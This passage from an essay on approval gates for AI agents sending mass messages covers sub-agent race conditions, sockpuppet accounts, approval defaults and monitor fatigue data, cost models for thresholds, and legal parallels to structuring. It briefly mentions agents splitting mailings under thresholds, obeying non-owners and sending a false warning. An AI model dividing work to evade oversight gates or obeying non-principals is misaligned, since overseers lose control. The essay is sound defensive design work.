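The law's structure is therefore useful, but its limits are too high. AI Village's agents signed their emails as AI systems and mostly weren't advertising anything for sale. Even if the law had covered them, their 300 attempts in two weeks would not have exceeded any of its three limits. An owner can use the same three time windows with much lower thresholds, and count distinct recipients instead of messages.

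### Ten sub-agents reading one total

A central count can still fail when several agents send at the same time. Suppose the charity allows its agents to write to a combined 100 recipients a day without approval. They have already written to 90, and ten sub-agents each have ten more emails ready. All ten check the total at the same moment and see 90. Each calculates that its own emails will bring the total to 100 and sends them, so the total reaches 190.

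If c is the total they all read, k the number of sub-agents and b the number of new recipients each adds, then:

worst total = c + k × b

Every sub-agent followed the rule and read a correct total. The problem is the delay between reading the total and sending. This may be a fraction of a second for programs that call a mail service directly, but it can be minutes for agents that use a browser. Claude Opus first recorded typing Pike's address at 18:37 and finished sending the email at 18:43. A total read at the start would not have included anything the other agents sent in those six minutes.

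To prevent this, each sub-agent has to reserve part of the allowance before it sends. It asks for ten places, and the counter checks the request and records it in a single step, during which it deals with no other request. It grants the places only if:

sent + reserved + requested ≤ limit

For the first sub-agent, the sum is 90 + 0 + 10 = 100, so it gets its places. For the second, the sum is 90 + 10 + 10 = 110, so the counter rejects the request. It rejects the other eight requests for the same reason, and the gate holds the emails from all nine sub-agents. The total stops at 100 even if all the requests arrive at the same instant.

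It is better for sub-agents to reserve named recipients rather than a number of places, because the counter can then skip anyone it has already counted. An email that takes four sessions to send, as Pike's did, would use one place instead of four. The counter can also warn a sub-agent when another has already claimed a recipient. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote to Heifer International and got separate rejections from different members of staff, which a shared list of organisations might have prevented.

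Reservations also need to expire. A sub-agent may reserve ten places, send four emails and crash, which leaves six places that nobody can use. The counter can release them after perhaps half an hour. But if the sub-agent was only slow, it might send the remaining six emails after the counter has given their places to another agent. The mail server should therefore refuse any message without a valid reservation. If nobody can tell whether a message went out, it should stay in the total.

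Another drawback of reserving in small batches is that the first sub-agent's ten emails go out before the coordinator has any record of the other 90. The delegating agent already has the size of the whole mailing, so it should reserve all 100 places before it starts any sub-agents. The total is then 90 + 100 = 190, and the gate holds the entire mailing. If the sub-agents still have to find the recipients, the delegating agent can reserve a maximum for each sub-agent and return the unused places.

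### Accounts with a hidden owner

Adding up messages by owner requires knowing who owns each account, which was often impossible on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined 405,707 comments and found that four accounts had written 131,399 of them, or 32.4%. On 877 posts, at least two of the four had commented, with a median gap of 12 seconds between them. They typically commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other accounts. Of their comments with a usable timestamp, 99.8% were from 5 February 2026. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts.

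Moltbook had no limit on comments per account. Such a limit would have stopped this flood, because even the least active of the four accounts wrote more than 14,000 comments. But the same person could have stayed under a limit of 100 a day by spreading the 118,199 comments known to be from 5 February over 1,200 accounts, each writing 98 or 99. New accounts would have been easy to get, since one human account could control hundreds of agents. Security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed.

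Spammers used the same trick long before AI agents existed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Criminal Spam Act of 2003* (2003), a report on an early version of section 1037, calls it "account churning". A spammer registers many accounts under false names, usually with an automatic program, and sends from one after another so that no provider sees the size of the whole mailing. The committee changed the bill to make clear that prosecutors could add up messages sent through any combination of these accounts. The final law applies this rule to anyone who falsely registers at least five accounts or two domains. The rule helps once investigators have connected the accounts, which may be long after the messages arrive.

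This is a bigger problem for platforms and regulators than for an owner controlling their own agents. The owner knows which accounts they have set up, and only has to worry about those an agent opens without telling them. A platform has to infer common ownership from behaviour. Li's evidence is persuasive because the short gaps recurred on hundreds of posts, but a platform that waited for that much evidence would act too late. With less evidence it would make mistakes. Many agents on Moltbook wake at regular intervals of four hours or more, so two with different owners may comment within seconds of each other by coincidence. A careful operator could also hide the pattern by adding random delays.

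### Many agents writing to one person

Agents can also burden a person when they have no common owner. In September 2026, Schneier, a well-known security expert, published two emails he had received. One, from an agent called Tenner, described what had stopped it from opening accounts on various websites during a 24-hour attempt to turn a small sum into $10. The other came from a self-described agent that had surveyed the sign-up forms of 477 online communities and found eight with traps for AI systems. Each agent had apparently written to Schneier once, about a subject he covers.

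A reader suggested that a person might be pretending to be an autonomous agent. Schneier agreed this was possible, though he thought both emails read like AI writing. Either way, the count is the same, because each sender sent one email. Two emails are no burden, but if 3,650 agents each wrote to Schneier once a year, he would get ten such emails a day, and no sender would come near any per-sender threshold.

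Agents may well write to the same people. Schneier supposes that the models' training data presents him as someone to contact about security problems. AI Village's agents also chose famous people, writing to Linus Torvalds, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton in the same week that they wrote to Pike and van Rossum. Sage could tell its ten agents to choose different people, but nobody can give that instruction to thousands of agents with different owners.

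These messages can be added together only on the recipient's side. A mail provider could limit how many emails from agents reach one person in a day and collect the rest in a separate folder, much as Meta limits the marketing messages each WhatsApp user receives. The provider would first have to recognise which emails come from agents. Tenner complained that websites block agents that identify themselves just as they block those that don't, which gives agents a reason to hide what they are. A limit that applied only to emails openly signed by an AI system would give them another reason to hide it.

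## Setting the numbers and deciding what they trigger

The lowest threshold an owner can set is one recipient, which means a human approves every message. OpenAI's Operator worked roughly this way in January 2025. It asked for confirmation before sending an email, and on email sites it paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the agent's mistakes by about 90%. OpenAI seems to have assumed that users notice a mistake when the agent asks them to confirm an action. If they often don't, a threshold of one is much less safe than it looks.

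### What agents ask now

Most large developers still have their agents ask before sending messages, but they let users turn this off. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to Apple's Messages app. Sending requires approval by default, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026). iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) adds that the user approves the text and the recipients, and can allow a single message or all future messages to that chat. OpenAI warns against allowing all future messages.

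For other connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings, which range from asking before ChatGPT reads anything to allowing every action. Sending a message may need extra review. OpenAI is stricter with developers whose agents operate a browser or desktop, advising that the agent ask immediately before it sends or posts anything, even if the user's original request allowed it. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that companies build in ChatGPT need human approval by default for actions that change something, but an agent's author can change this.

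Google designed its agent Gemini Spark to ask before sending communications, but Google warns in *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* that its safeguards don't guarantee protection against every risk. Mistral lets a user approve one action or choose "Always allow" for the rest of the session. That permission applies to a command, so a user who grants it for a note to one volunteer apparently also grants it for an email to 300 strangers.

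Anthropic has moved furthest from asking users to approve every action. On 22 October 2026 it announced that, from the following week, new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would default to Auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most prompts. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises people to watch closely, or switch back to manual approval, when Claude sends messages in their name.

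### How well people check

To defend the change, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone proves little, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

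Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so the two together would have missed 110.

These were coding commands, not messages, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated alternative. A coordinator can probably judge an invitation more easily than a tester can judge a line of code. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, although they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. An owner shouldn't apply the exact rates to email, but the decline over a session seems more likely to apply, since repetition is tiring whatever the prompts are about.

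Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes but only 3% of individual requests. People turn down plans for many reasons besides danger, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, the difference suggests that users pay more attention to larger decisions, and that they will give more thought to one question about a whole campaign than to 300 questions about single emails. OpenAI similarly advises developers to group well-defined actions that are about to happen into one confirmation, but to leave out future steps that are still unclear.

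People who get too many prompts also turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for command-line instructions, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes having to approve every change that ChatGPT makes to a set of project records, and asks for an option to allow bulk updates for 30 minutes. An owner who starts with a threshold of one may therefore end up with no gate.

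### Microsoft's cancelled limit

Even a limit in the thousands can be too low. Microsoft planned to let each Exchange Online mailbox write to at most 2,000 external recipients in any 24 hours. It proposed the limit in April 2024 for a January 2025 start, then postponed it to April 2026 after customers objected, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit*. Microsoft dropped the plan indefinitely in January 2026, and its *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) explains that customers had reported "significant operational challenges".

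Microsoft's usage data had shown that few mailboxes would exceed the limit, but Office 365 for IT Pros points out that some of those mailboxes sent important business mail. One of the site's readers described renewal notices that go to about 38,000 companies over five days, once a year. That is 7,600 a day, nearly four times the planned limit, though the sender would have been below it for the other 51 weeks. Microsoft's bulk service could have handled the notices, but it costs extra and is hard for non-technical staff to set up.

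The harm from false alarms therefore depended less on how many senders the limit affected than on which messages it would stop and whether the sender had another way to send them. An approval gate does much less harm because it only delays a message. The company with the renewal notices would have needed one approval a year. This means an owner can set the threshold for approval far lower than the threshold for refusal.

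### FINRA's threshold of 25

American brokerage firms already follow a rule that uses the number of recipients to decide when a person must approve a message. *2210. Communications with the Public*, from the industry's self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), covers written messages to retail investors, meaning anyone who isn't an institutional investor. If a message goes to more than 25 of them within any 30 calendar days, a registered principal, who is a qualified supervisor, must generally approve it before the firm uses it. A message that goes to 25 or fewer in that period counts as correspondence, which the firm must still supervise and review but doesn't have to approve in advance.

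The rule has several features that an owner of an agent could use:

- The count includes people to whom the firm makes a message available, so a web page can exceed the threshold without the firm sending anything.
- Existing customers count as much as strangers.
- The 30-day window slides.
- A firm can't treat a message as meant for institutions if it has reason to believe that someone will forward even an excerpt to a retail investor.

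It also has a gap because it counts recipients only over a 30-day window. A firm could send the same letter to 25 new people every 30 days, about 300 a year, without advance approval.

Posts on interactive online forums don't need approval before use if the firm supervises them like correspondence. The same is true of messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. A forum conversation can't wait for a supervisor to approve each post, and the reason for letting an agent send routine public replies is similar. A static post, which stays up unchanged and isn't part of a conversation, does need approval.

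FINRA now wants to replace the approval requirement. Its *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) notes that the line between static and interactive posts has blurred, since people can comment on and share almost anything, and that the speed and volume of AI-generated messages make advance approval harder. Under the proposal, each firm would decide which retail communications need advance approval, based on factors such as who prepared the message, how the firm will distribute it and whether it recommends an investment. A firm that lets some messages go out without review would have to train its staff and monitor what they send. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026.

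FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection, because the content standards for messages would stay the same. This is plausible for firms that a regulator can inspect and fine. An agent's owner usually has no such regulator, so a fixed number that suits the owner is more useful in that case.

### Four numbers with four purposes

An owner might be tempted to copy one of four existing figures: FINRA's 25, the 100 messages a day in American criminal law, the 2,000 that Microsoft abandoned, or the 5,000 at which Google treats a domain as a bulk sender.

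| Figure | What it counts | Period | What happens at the limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Retail investors who get the same communication | 30 days | A qualified supervisor approves it before use | To protect investors from misleading claims |
| 100 | Commercial emails | 24 hours | Sending more is a crime if the sender also used certain deceptive methods | To reserve prosecution for spam on a large scale |
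| 2,000 | One mailbox's recipients outside the organisation | 24 hours | The service would have blocked further external mail | To keep bulk mail off a service meant for correspondence |
| 5,000 | Emails from one domain to personal Gmail accounts | 24 hours | The sender must authenticate mail and make unsubscribing easy | To make large senders identifiable and easy to leave |

A sender who met Google's daily threshold for 30 days would send 150,000 emails, which is 6,000 times FINRA's figure for the same period. Both figures are reasonable because Google's triggers a requirement to add an unsubscribe link, which takes a few minutes once, while FINRA's requires a supervisor to read every new text.

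Only the threshold of 25 was meant to trigger human approval, so it is the most relevant precedent. But it assumes a paid, qualified reviewer and readers who could lose their savings. If a charity copied it, a volunteer coordinator would have to check repair café notices as if they were advertisements for investment funds. An owner who copied the threshold of 100 or 5,000 would let through most of the mailings described so far, including everything AI Village's agents sent.

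Figures from companies that sell email services for agents have no better basis. A sample policy from Nylas limits an agent to 200 emails a day and 50 an hour, and explains that a daily limit alone can't stop a burst that uses up the day's allowance in minutes. That justifies having both limits, but Nylas gives no evidence that either number prevents harm. Under this policy, the charity's agent could email its 300 strangers over two days without anyone checking the emails first.

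### Working out a number from past sending

An owner can find a suitable threshold from its own records and two estimates of cost:

1. List the tasks of the past year that involved sending messages. Work out how many distinct recipients each one reached, and weight them in the same way as the rule will.
2. Plot the number of tasks against their size. If there is a wide gap, for example no tasks between 30 and 200, any threshold in the gap holds the same tasks and the owner can stop here.
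3. Estimate the cost of a false alarm, which is mainly the time it takes to check a task, and the cost of a miss, which grows with the number of recipients.
4. Add up both costs for each possible threshold and choose the one with the lowest total.

All the figures in the following example are invented. In the past year the charity carried out 1,200 tasks, with no obvious gap:

| Weighted count of the task | Number of tasks | Their combined weighted count |
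|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 to 24 | 120 | 1,800 |
| 25 to 49 | 50 | 1,800 |
| 50 to 99 | 20 | 1,400 |
| 100 to 249 | 8 | 1,200 |
| 250 or more | 2 | 800 |

Checking a task takes the coordinator 5 minutes. About 2% of tasks contain a serious mistake, such as a wrong date, and each mistake costs 10 minutes per recipient, including the recipients' time and the work of correcting it. The coordinator catches half of the mistakes in the tasks that the gate holds. The total cost in minutes is then:

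total cost = a × H + p × c × (B + (1 − q) × A)

Here a is the time per check, H is the number of tasks held, p is the share of tasks with a mistake, c is the time lost per recipient of a mistake, and q is the share of mistakes that the coordinator catches. B is the total number of recipients for tasks below the threshold, and A is the total for the tasks held. With a threshold of 50, the gate holds 30 tasks, so the total time is 5 × 30 + 0.02 × 10 × (5,600 + 0.5 × 3,400), or 1,610 minutes.

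| Threshold | Tasks held | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 1,200 | 6,000 | 900 | 6,900 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| 25 | 80 | 400 | 1,280 | 1,680 |
| 50 | 30 | 150 | 1,460 | 1,610 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 1,600 | 1,650 |
| 250 | 2 | 10 | 1,720 | 1,730 |
| No gate | 0 | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The best of these thresholds is 50, but 25 and 100 raise the total minutes by less than 5%, so the choice between 40 and 60 matters little. Requiring approval for everything is by far the worst choice, even though the table assumes that the coordinator stays alert through 1,200 checks. If the coordinator caught only 5% of the mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, the total would be 7,710 minutes, more than four times the total with no gate.

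There is also a shortcut. Checking a task of size T costs a minutes and saves q × p × c × T minutes on average, so it is worth checking once T reaches:

T = a ÷ (q × p × c)

With the charity's figures, this is 5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.02 × 10), or 50. If a mistake wasted 100 minutes of each recipient's time, for instance because the messages contained payment details, the threshold would fall to 5. If the coordinator caught only 5% of mistakes, it would rise to 500, because a check that misses most mistakes isn't worth much time. In that case, it makes more sense to improve the check than to raise the threshold.

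The least reliable input is the estimate of how much harm a mistake does. The calculation assumes that this harm grows in proportion to the audience and that the past year was typical, but a single year may well contain nothing like the false warning the agent Ash sent to its whole mailing list. An owner should repeat the calculation with a much higher estimate of harm and see how far the threshold moves. The record may also date from when people wrote all the emails. An agent makes mailings easier, so there will probably be more of them, and the owner should redo the calculation after a few months.

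An owner without any record should start with a low threshold. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's reviewers found that 69% of the 1,295 communications filed by firms in their first year broke its standards, compared with 10% of the 172,898 that firms filed after first use. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different kinds of material. But a new agent with a new owner probably also makes more mistakes at first, and the owner can raise the threshold as fewer problems turn up during approval.

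### A complete rule for the charity

The charity can now combine its choices into one rule. The numbers suit its invented record and nobody else's.

**Counting.** The software counts distinct recipients at the point where messages leave, across all the charity's agents, sub-agents and scripts. A stranger counts as 1 and an existing contact as 0.2. Direct answers to people who wrote first don't count, and nor do messages that a human has approved. The software compares the totals with these thresholds over three sliding windows:

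| Window | One campaign | All campaigns together |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 50 | 150 |
| 30 days | 100 | 1,000 |
| 365 days | 200 | 8,000 |

**Public posts.** Every new post or page needs approval, and so does any message sent in the hope that it will be published. A public reply doesn't need approval if it meets all four conditions for routine replies described earlier.

**Consequences.** Each message falls into one of three tiers:

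| Tier | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Every total stays below its threshold, or a public reply meets the conditions | The message goes out and the software keeps a record |
| One approval | A total reaches a threshold, a list has an unknown size, a mailing goes to at least 20 people who make up more than half of the address book, or the agent wants to publish a new post | The software holds everything in the campaign that hasn't gone out until a human approves or rejects it |
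| Refuse | A campaign would reach a weighted count of 1,000, a recipient has asked for no more messages, or one person would get more than five messages in an hour | The agent can't send the messages concerned, even with approval |

The 50 comes from the calculation. The campaign thresholds rise slowly over the longer windows so that they catch mailings sent in small batches. An agent that writes to 25 new strangers a day reaches the 30-day threshold on the fourth day. An agent with a standing instruction to look for supporters can write to about 16 strangers a month all year without asking.

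The thresholds for all campaigns combined are a backstop in case the software doesn't recognise that several tasks belong together. In the charity's record, the tasks below 50 had a combined count of 5,600 over a year, or about 15 a day and 460 in 30 days. The thresholds leave plenty of room for a busy day but less for a busy year. When a total reaches one of them, the coordinator should look through the recent tasks as well as the new one, because the new one may be harmless on its own.

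When the agent refuses to send a mailing, people need another way to send it, as Microsoft's customers made clear. The charity's two largest tasks had a combined count of 800, so a limit of 1,000 for one campaign should rarely be reached. If it is, the agent can prepare the mailing and a person can send it through the charity's newsletter service after a colleague has checked it. This mailing should also leave out anyone who has asked for no more messages.

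If the agent adds 30 names or rewrites a paragraph after an approval, it has to ask again. Unused approvals expire after two days because an invitation's details can become wrong before it is sent. The charity doesn't offer an "always allow" button for campaigns, since one click would end the approval requirement.

### What the approver must see

The calculation assumed that the coordinator catches half of the mistakes. Whether this is realistic depends largely on what the approval screen shows. According to OpenAI, a request for confirmation should explain the action and its risk, and if it involves sensitive data, which data the agent will share, with whom and why. For a mass mailing, the coordinator needs to see:

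- the number of people who will get the message after the software has expanded every list, with strangers and existing contacts listed separately
- the reason for the request, such as a threshold the campaign has reached or a list of unknown size
- the owner's original instruction in the owner's own words, so that it is obvious if the agent thought of the mailing itself
- the message as it will look in a recipient's inbox, including the visible addresses
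- any claim about a named person or organisation, with the agent's source for it
- what the agent has already sent in the same campaign, and what will happen if the coordinator declines

Such a screen could have revealed the size of the NHS list, the visible addresses in Bee Cheng Hiang's email and the false claim about Heifer International.

The text is harder to check when an agent has written every email separately. Reading 300 emails at 20 seconds each takes 100 minutes, and few coordinators will do it. The simplest solution is a template in which only the recipient's name changes, so one reading covers the whole mailing. Similarly, FINRA says brokerage firms don't have to file a communication with it if the communication follows a template they have already filed and differs only in limited ways, such as updated statistics.

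If the charity wants individual emails, the coordinator can read a random sample. When a share f of the emails is faulty, the chance that a sample of k emails contains at least one of them is roughly:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

A sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one faulty email if a tenth of the emails are faulty, but only an 18% chance if one in a hundred is. Sampling can therefore reveal a widespread problem, but it will usually miss a single bad email. To help catch those, the software should add every email that names a third person or contains an amount of money to the sample. The sample also has to come from the whole batch, because the first few emails may be the best ones, as they were in AI Village.

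The request must also reach someone who can answer it. Microsoft is previewing a feature in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, that emails review requests to a person chosen in advance. The charity could do the same and name a deputy for holidays. Afterwards it should keep the text, the dates of use and the approver's name, which are among the records FINRA requires brokerage firms to keep.

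Under this rule, the charity's original four announcements form one campaign. The 300 emails to strangers, the 100 sent through sub-agents and the 40 to volunteers give a weighted count of 300 + 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 408, and the post needs approval whatever the count. If each group of emails uses a template, the coordinator gets one request containing three short emails and a post. If every message needed approval, the coordinator would have received 441 requests, 391 of them after the first 50.

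## Testing the rule for what it misses

The charity's rule rests on invented records and a handful of incidents, so it probably has gaps that nobody has noticed. A reviewer can find some of them before the agent sends any mail:

1. Describe each case in enough detail to count: how many people get the message, whether they know the owner, what it says and how long the sending takes.
2. Ask two people who didn't write the rule what should happen. They can let the messages go, hold them for approval or stop them, and should name the harm that worries them. If they disagree, the owner first has to settle what the rule is for.
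3. Run the case through the software with outgoing mail switched off.
4. Compare the result with the two people's verdict and record any miss or false alarm. If the rule acts late, record how many people have already received a message.
5. Halve and double the size of the case and run it again.

Ten cases are enough for a start:

| Case | What the charity's agent does | Sensible verdict |
|---|---|---|
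| Large account | Publishes one post to 80,000 followers | Hold |
| Small batches | Writes to 10 new strangers every weekday for four weeks | Hold |
| Large list | Sends one email to a list whose 5,000 members it can't see | Hold |
| Individual emails | Writes 60 different emails to 60 strangers in a day | Hold |
| Alarm | Warns all 800 existing contacts about a named person | Hold |
| Repetition | Sends 500 messages to two contacts in an hour | Stop |
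| Sub-agents | Divides 100 strangers among four sub-agents | Hold |
| Journalist | Sends a freelance journalist an accusation against the town council | Hold |
| Newsletter | Sends the quarterly newsletter to 600 subscribers | Let go |
| Safety notice | Tells all 800 existing contacts, at 2 a.m., that plugs fitted at the repair café can catch fire | Let go |

Several of these come from real incidents: AI Village's emails (small batches and individual emails), the NHS email (large list), Ash's false warning (alarm) and OpenClaw's iMessages (repetition).

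### Results for five rules

The complete rule competes with four simple ones, each of which uses a single measure:

- **Recipients:** hold at 50 recipients from one agent in 24 hours.
- **Strangers:** hold at 50 strangers from one agent in 24 hours.
- **Reach:** hold any post from an account with at least 10,000 followers.
- **Combined recipients:** hold at 50 recipients from all the charity's agents in 30 days.

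The simple rules count addresses as the agent enters them, without expanding lists. Every case starts with the counters at zero.

| Case | Recipients | Strangers | Reach | Combined recipients | Complete rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large account | Miss | Miss | Right | Miss | Right |
| Small batches | Miss | Miss | Miss | Late, after 40 people | Late, after 90 people |
| Large list | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Right |
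| Individual emails | Right | Right | Miss | Right | Right |
| Alarm | Right | Miss | Miss | Right | Right |
| Repetition | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Right |
| Sub-agents | Miss | Miss | Miss | Right | Right |
| Journalist | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Newsletter | False alarm | Right | Right | False alarm | False alarm |
| Safety notice | False alarm | Right | Right | False alarm | False alarm |
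| Right or late | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The reach rule doesn't cover email, so it catches only the post. The other three simple rules miss the post because it has no recipients. They also miss the large list, which is a single address, and the repetition, which involves only two people.

The small batches stay under any daily limit, and each sub-agent stays under any per-agent limit. A rule that counts only strangers would miss the alarm case, because none of the people in it are strangers.

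The complete rule treats a message to the press as a public post, but it misses a message to a freelance journalist who uses an ordinary email address. It holds the newsletter and the safety notice because, even at a weight of 0.2, their recipients count as 120 and 160 people, over the threshold of 50.

The alarm and the safety notice have the same recipients and the same count but opposite verdicts, so no rule based only on the audience can get both right.

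The complete rule's score of seven out of ten overstates how well it works, because the charity wrote it with most of these incidents in mind. Someone else should write a second set of cases and withhold it until the rule is finished. Shapira and colleagues describe behavior that could be used in these cases, including agents obeying people who weren't their owners and agents getting stuck in loops.

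The reviewer also can't tell from ten unusual cases how often a rule would interrupt ordinary work. The combined count does best of the simple rules on these cases, but the charity's everyday tasks have a weighted count of about 15 a day. A plain count of everyone its agents write to would probably pass 50 within a few days and stay above it, so the gate would hold nearly everything. The reviewer should therefore run the past year's 1,200 tasks through each rule as well.

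### What it would cost to mend the complete rule

The problem of small batches is fairly easy to fix. If the agent has to register the whole plan before it starts, the software counts 200 strangers on the first day and holds the first batch. This only works if the agent has a plan and reports it. Lowering the 30-day threshold for a campaign from 100 to 50 doesn't require a reported plan, but it still lets 40 emails out and interrupts more of the slow, legitimate searches for supporters.

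Halving the number of individual emails reveals another miss, since the rule lets the agent send 30 unrequested emails to strangers without approval. A threshold of 25 would catch them. By the charity's earlier estimates, this would add 50 approvals a year and raise the combined burden of checks and mistakes by 70 minutes. An owner who minds annoying strangers more than the estimates assume might well accept that increase.

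The false alarm for the newsletter may not be worth fixing. With the same estimates, a check takes 5 minutes and saves an average of 12 minutes (0.5 × 0.02 × 10 × 120). The check is worthwhile unless fewer than one issue in 120 contains a serious mistake. As with the emails to the volunteers, whether the newsletter should count as mass communication depends on which harm the rule is meant to prevent.

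The safety notice is the most serious false alarm, because the gate could hold it until the coordinator wakes up. A rule that automatically sends held messages if nobody answers within half an hour would also release the alarm about a named person. It would be safer to approve the wording of a safety notice in advance, with blanks for the product and the fault, and have someone on call to confirm the facts. A small charity may struggle to find someone to be on call.

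The rule also blocks messages to anyone who has asked for no more of them, and some of those people may own a dangerous plug. A human should be able to override the block for a safety notice. A business with 5,000 customers would need the same override for the size limit, because its customers, weighted at 0.2 each, add up to 1,000, the point at which the rule blocks a campaign altogether.

### Consequential messages to one person

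This test misses the journalist case, but if a message to one person counted as "mass", every email would. The message is better described as *consequential*, meaning that a mistake could do serious harm however few people receive it. The agent Tenner sent its email to one person, Schneier, who then published it. Tenner's operator had forbidden it to borrow the operator's identity, forge documents or claim to be human, but none of these rules limited whom it could write to.

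A message to a regulator can matter just as much even if nobody publishes it, because the regulator may open an investigation. An email can also create an obligation. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that American statutes provide for contracts formed by software without human review. An agent that accepts a supplier's price may therefore commit the charity to paying it.

The charity's formula for the threshold can be turned round to find out when a single message deserves a check. With an audience of one, a check is worthwhile if a mistake would cost at least:

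c = a ÷ (q × p)

Here a is the 5 minutes a check takes, q is the share of mistakes the coordinator catches (half), and p is the share of tasks with a mistake (2%). The result is 500 minutes, a little over eight hours. A misspelt name in a thank-you note does far less harm than losing that much time, but a false complaint to a licensing authority could easily do more.

The charity could require approval for a message to any number of people if it:

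- accuses a named person or organisation
- goes to someone who can investigate, punish or publish
- accepts terms or promises money
- reveals private information about someone else

Checking two such messages a week would take about 520 minutes a year, compared with 150 minutes for tasks above the threshold of 50, so the list should stay short. It also needs its own test cases, because software has to recognise these messages from their content and recipients. The journalist case would now pass because of the accusation alone, provided the software recognises the accusation.

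### Two remedies from banking law

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers keep their transactions just below that amount. This was once hard to prevent. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) describes an earlier case in which a customer bought nine cheques on nine days, totalling $75,000, with none above $10,000. An appeals court overturned his conviction because he had no duty to tell the bank what he was doing, and the bank had no duty to report a scheme it didn't know about.

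One remedy is to add transactions together. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* section, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that either the cash in or the cash out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count toward the total. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in cash in one account and $6,000 in another on the same day. The bank must report the $11,000 total if it knows about both deposits.

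This only works if someone knows the total. In a letter to FinCEN, a money-transfer firm described a customer who gave $7,000 to each of two local representatives on the same day. Neither representative knew about the other transaction, but the firm knew about both and so had the knowledge that the regulation requires. The court in Bank of New England went further and approved an instruction that a bank's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know at work. Under that principle, the charity would be responsible for a mailing to 100 people even if each sub-agent knew about only 25 of them.

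The other remedy is to prohibit splitting activity to avoid a rule. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" a reporting requirement, to attempt to do so, or to help someone else do so. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten in aggravated cases. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that the offence covers transactions of any amount, on one or more days and at one or more institutions.

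The two remedies cover different gaps. If a customer deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, the aggregation rule doesn't combine them, because they fall on different business days. The prohibition applies if the customer meant to avoid the report, but someone has to prove that intent.

The charity already aggregates messages by campaign, across agents and over three sliding windows. It could add a sentence saying that nobody may divide a campaign, or have an agent divide it, to avoid approval. That would cover a coordinator who gives ten separate instructions so that the software doesn't connect them. The charity should still rely mainly on aggregation, because it requires no judgment about anyone's motives.

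### Whether an agent can have a purpose

Purpose is hard to establish even for people. In *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994), a gambler with a casino debt had bought cheques for less than $10,000 each from different banks. He admitted that he wanted to avoid the report. The U.S. Supreme Court still reversed his conviction, because the law then punished only "willful" violations and the jury did not have to decide whether he knew that structuring was illegal. The court added that people may split up cash for reasons other than hiding a crime, such as fear of burglary if others learn about the money.

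Congress then removed the word "willfully" from the offence. The government now has to prove that the person structured transactions, knew about the bank's duty to report and intended to evade it, according to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA).

Legal scholars disagree about whether intent makes sense for software. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI agents don't have intentions as humans do. They want the law either to presume that an agent intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or to hold the people who use it to a standard of reasonable care. Gervais and Nay reply that courts have always been able to infer intent from conduct, and that they convict corporations,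 which have no minds.

The disagreement matters less here than it seems, because both papers place the responsibility on people. But the presumption Ayres and Balkin propose would be too strict for the charity's prohibition, because it would make every division of the emails look like avoidance. When an agent divides 100 emails among four sub-agents, it is foreseeable that none of them will reach 50, even if the agent only wanted to finish sooner.

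Observable behaviour may be better evidence. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using an AI system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, then tracing the result back to the developers, deployers and users whose choices shaped it. It warns that a general instruction and several layers of sub-agents can obscure that link.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence. The average determines how much oversight the system needs. They have not yet validated the test, and even a validated test would show only whether a system pursues goals in an organised way, not whether it split a particular mailing to avoid a threshold.

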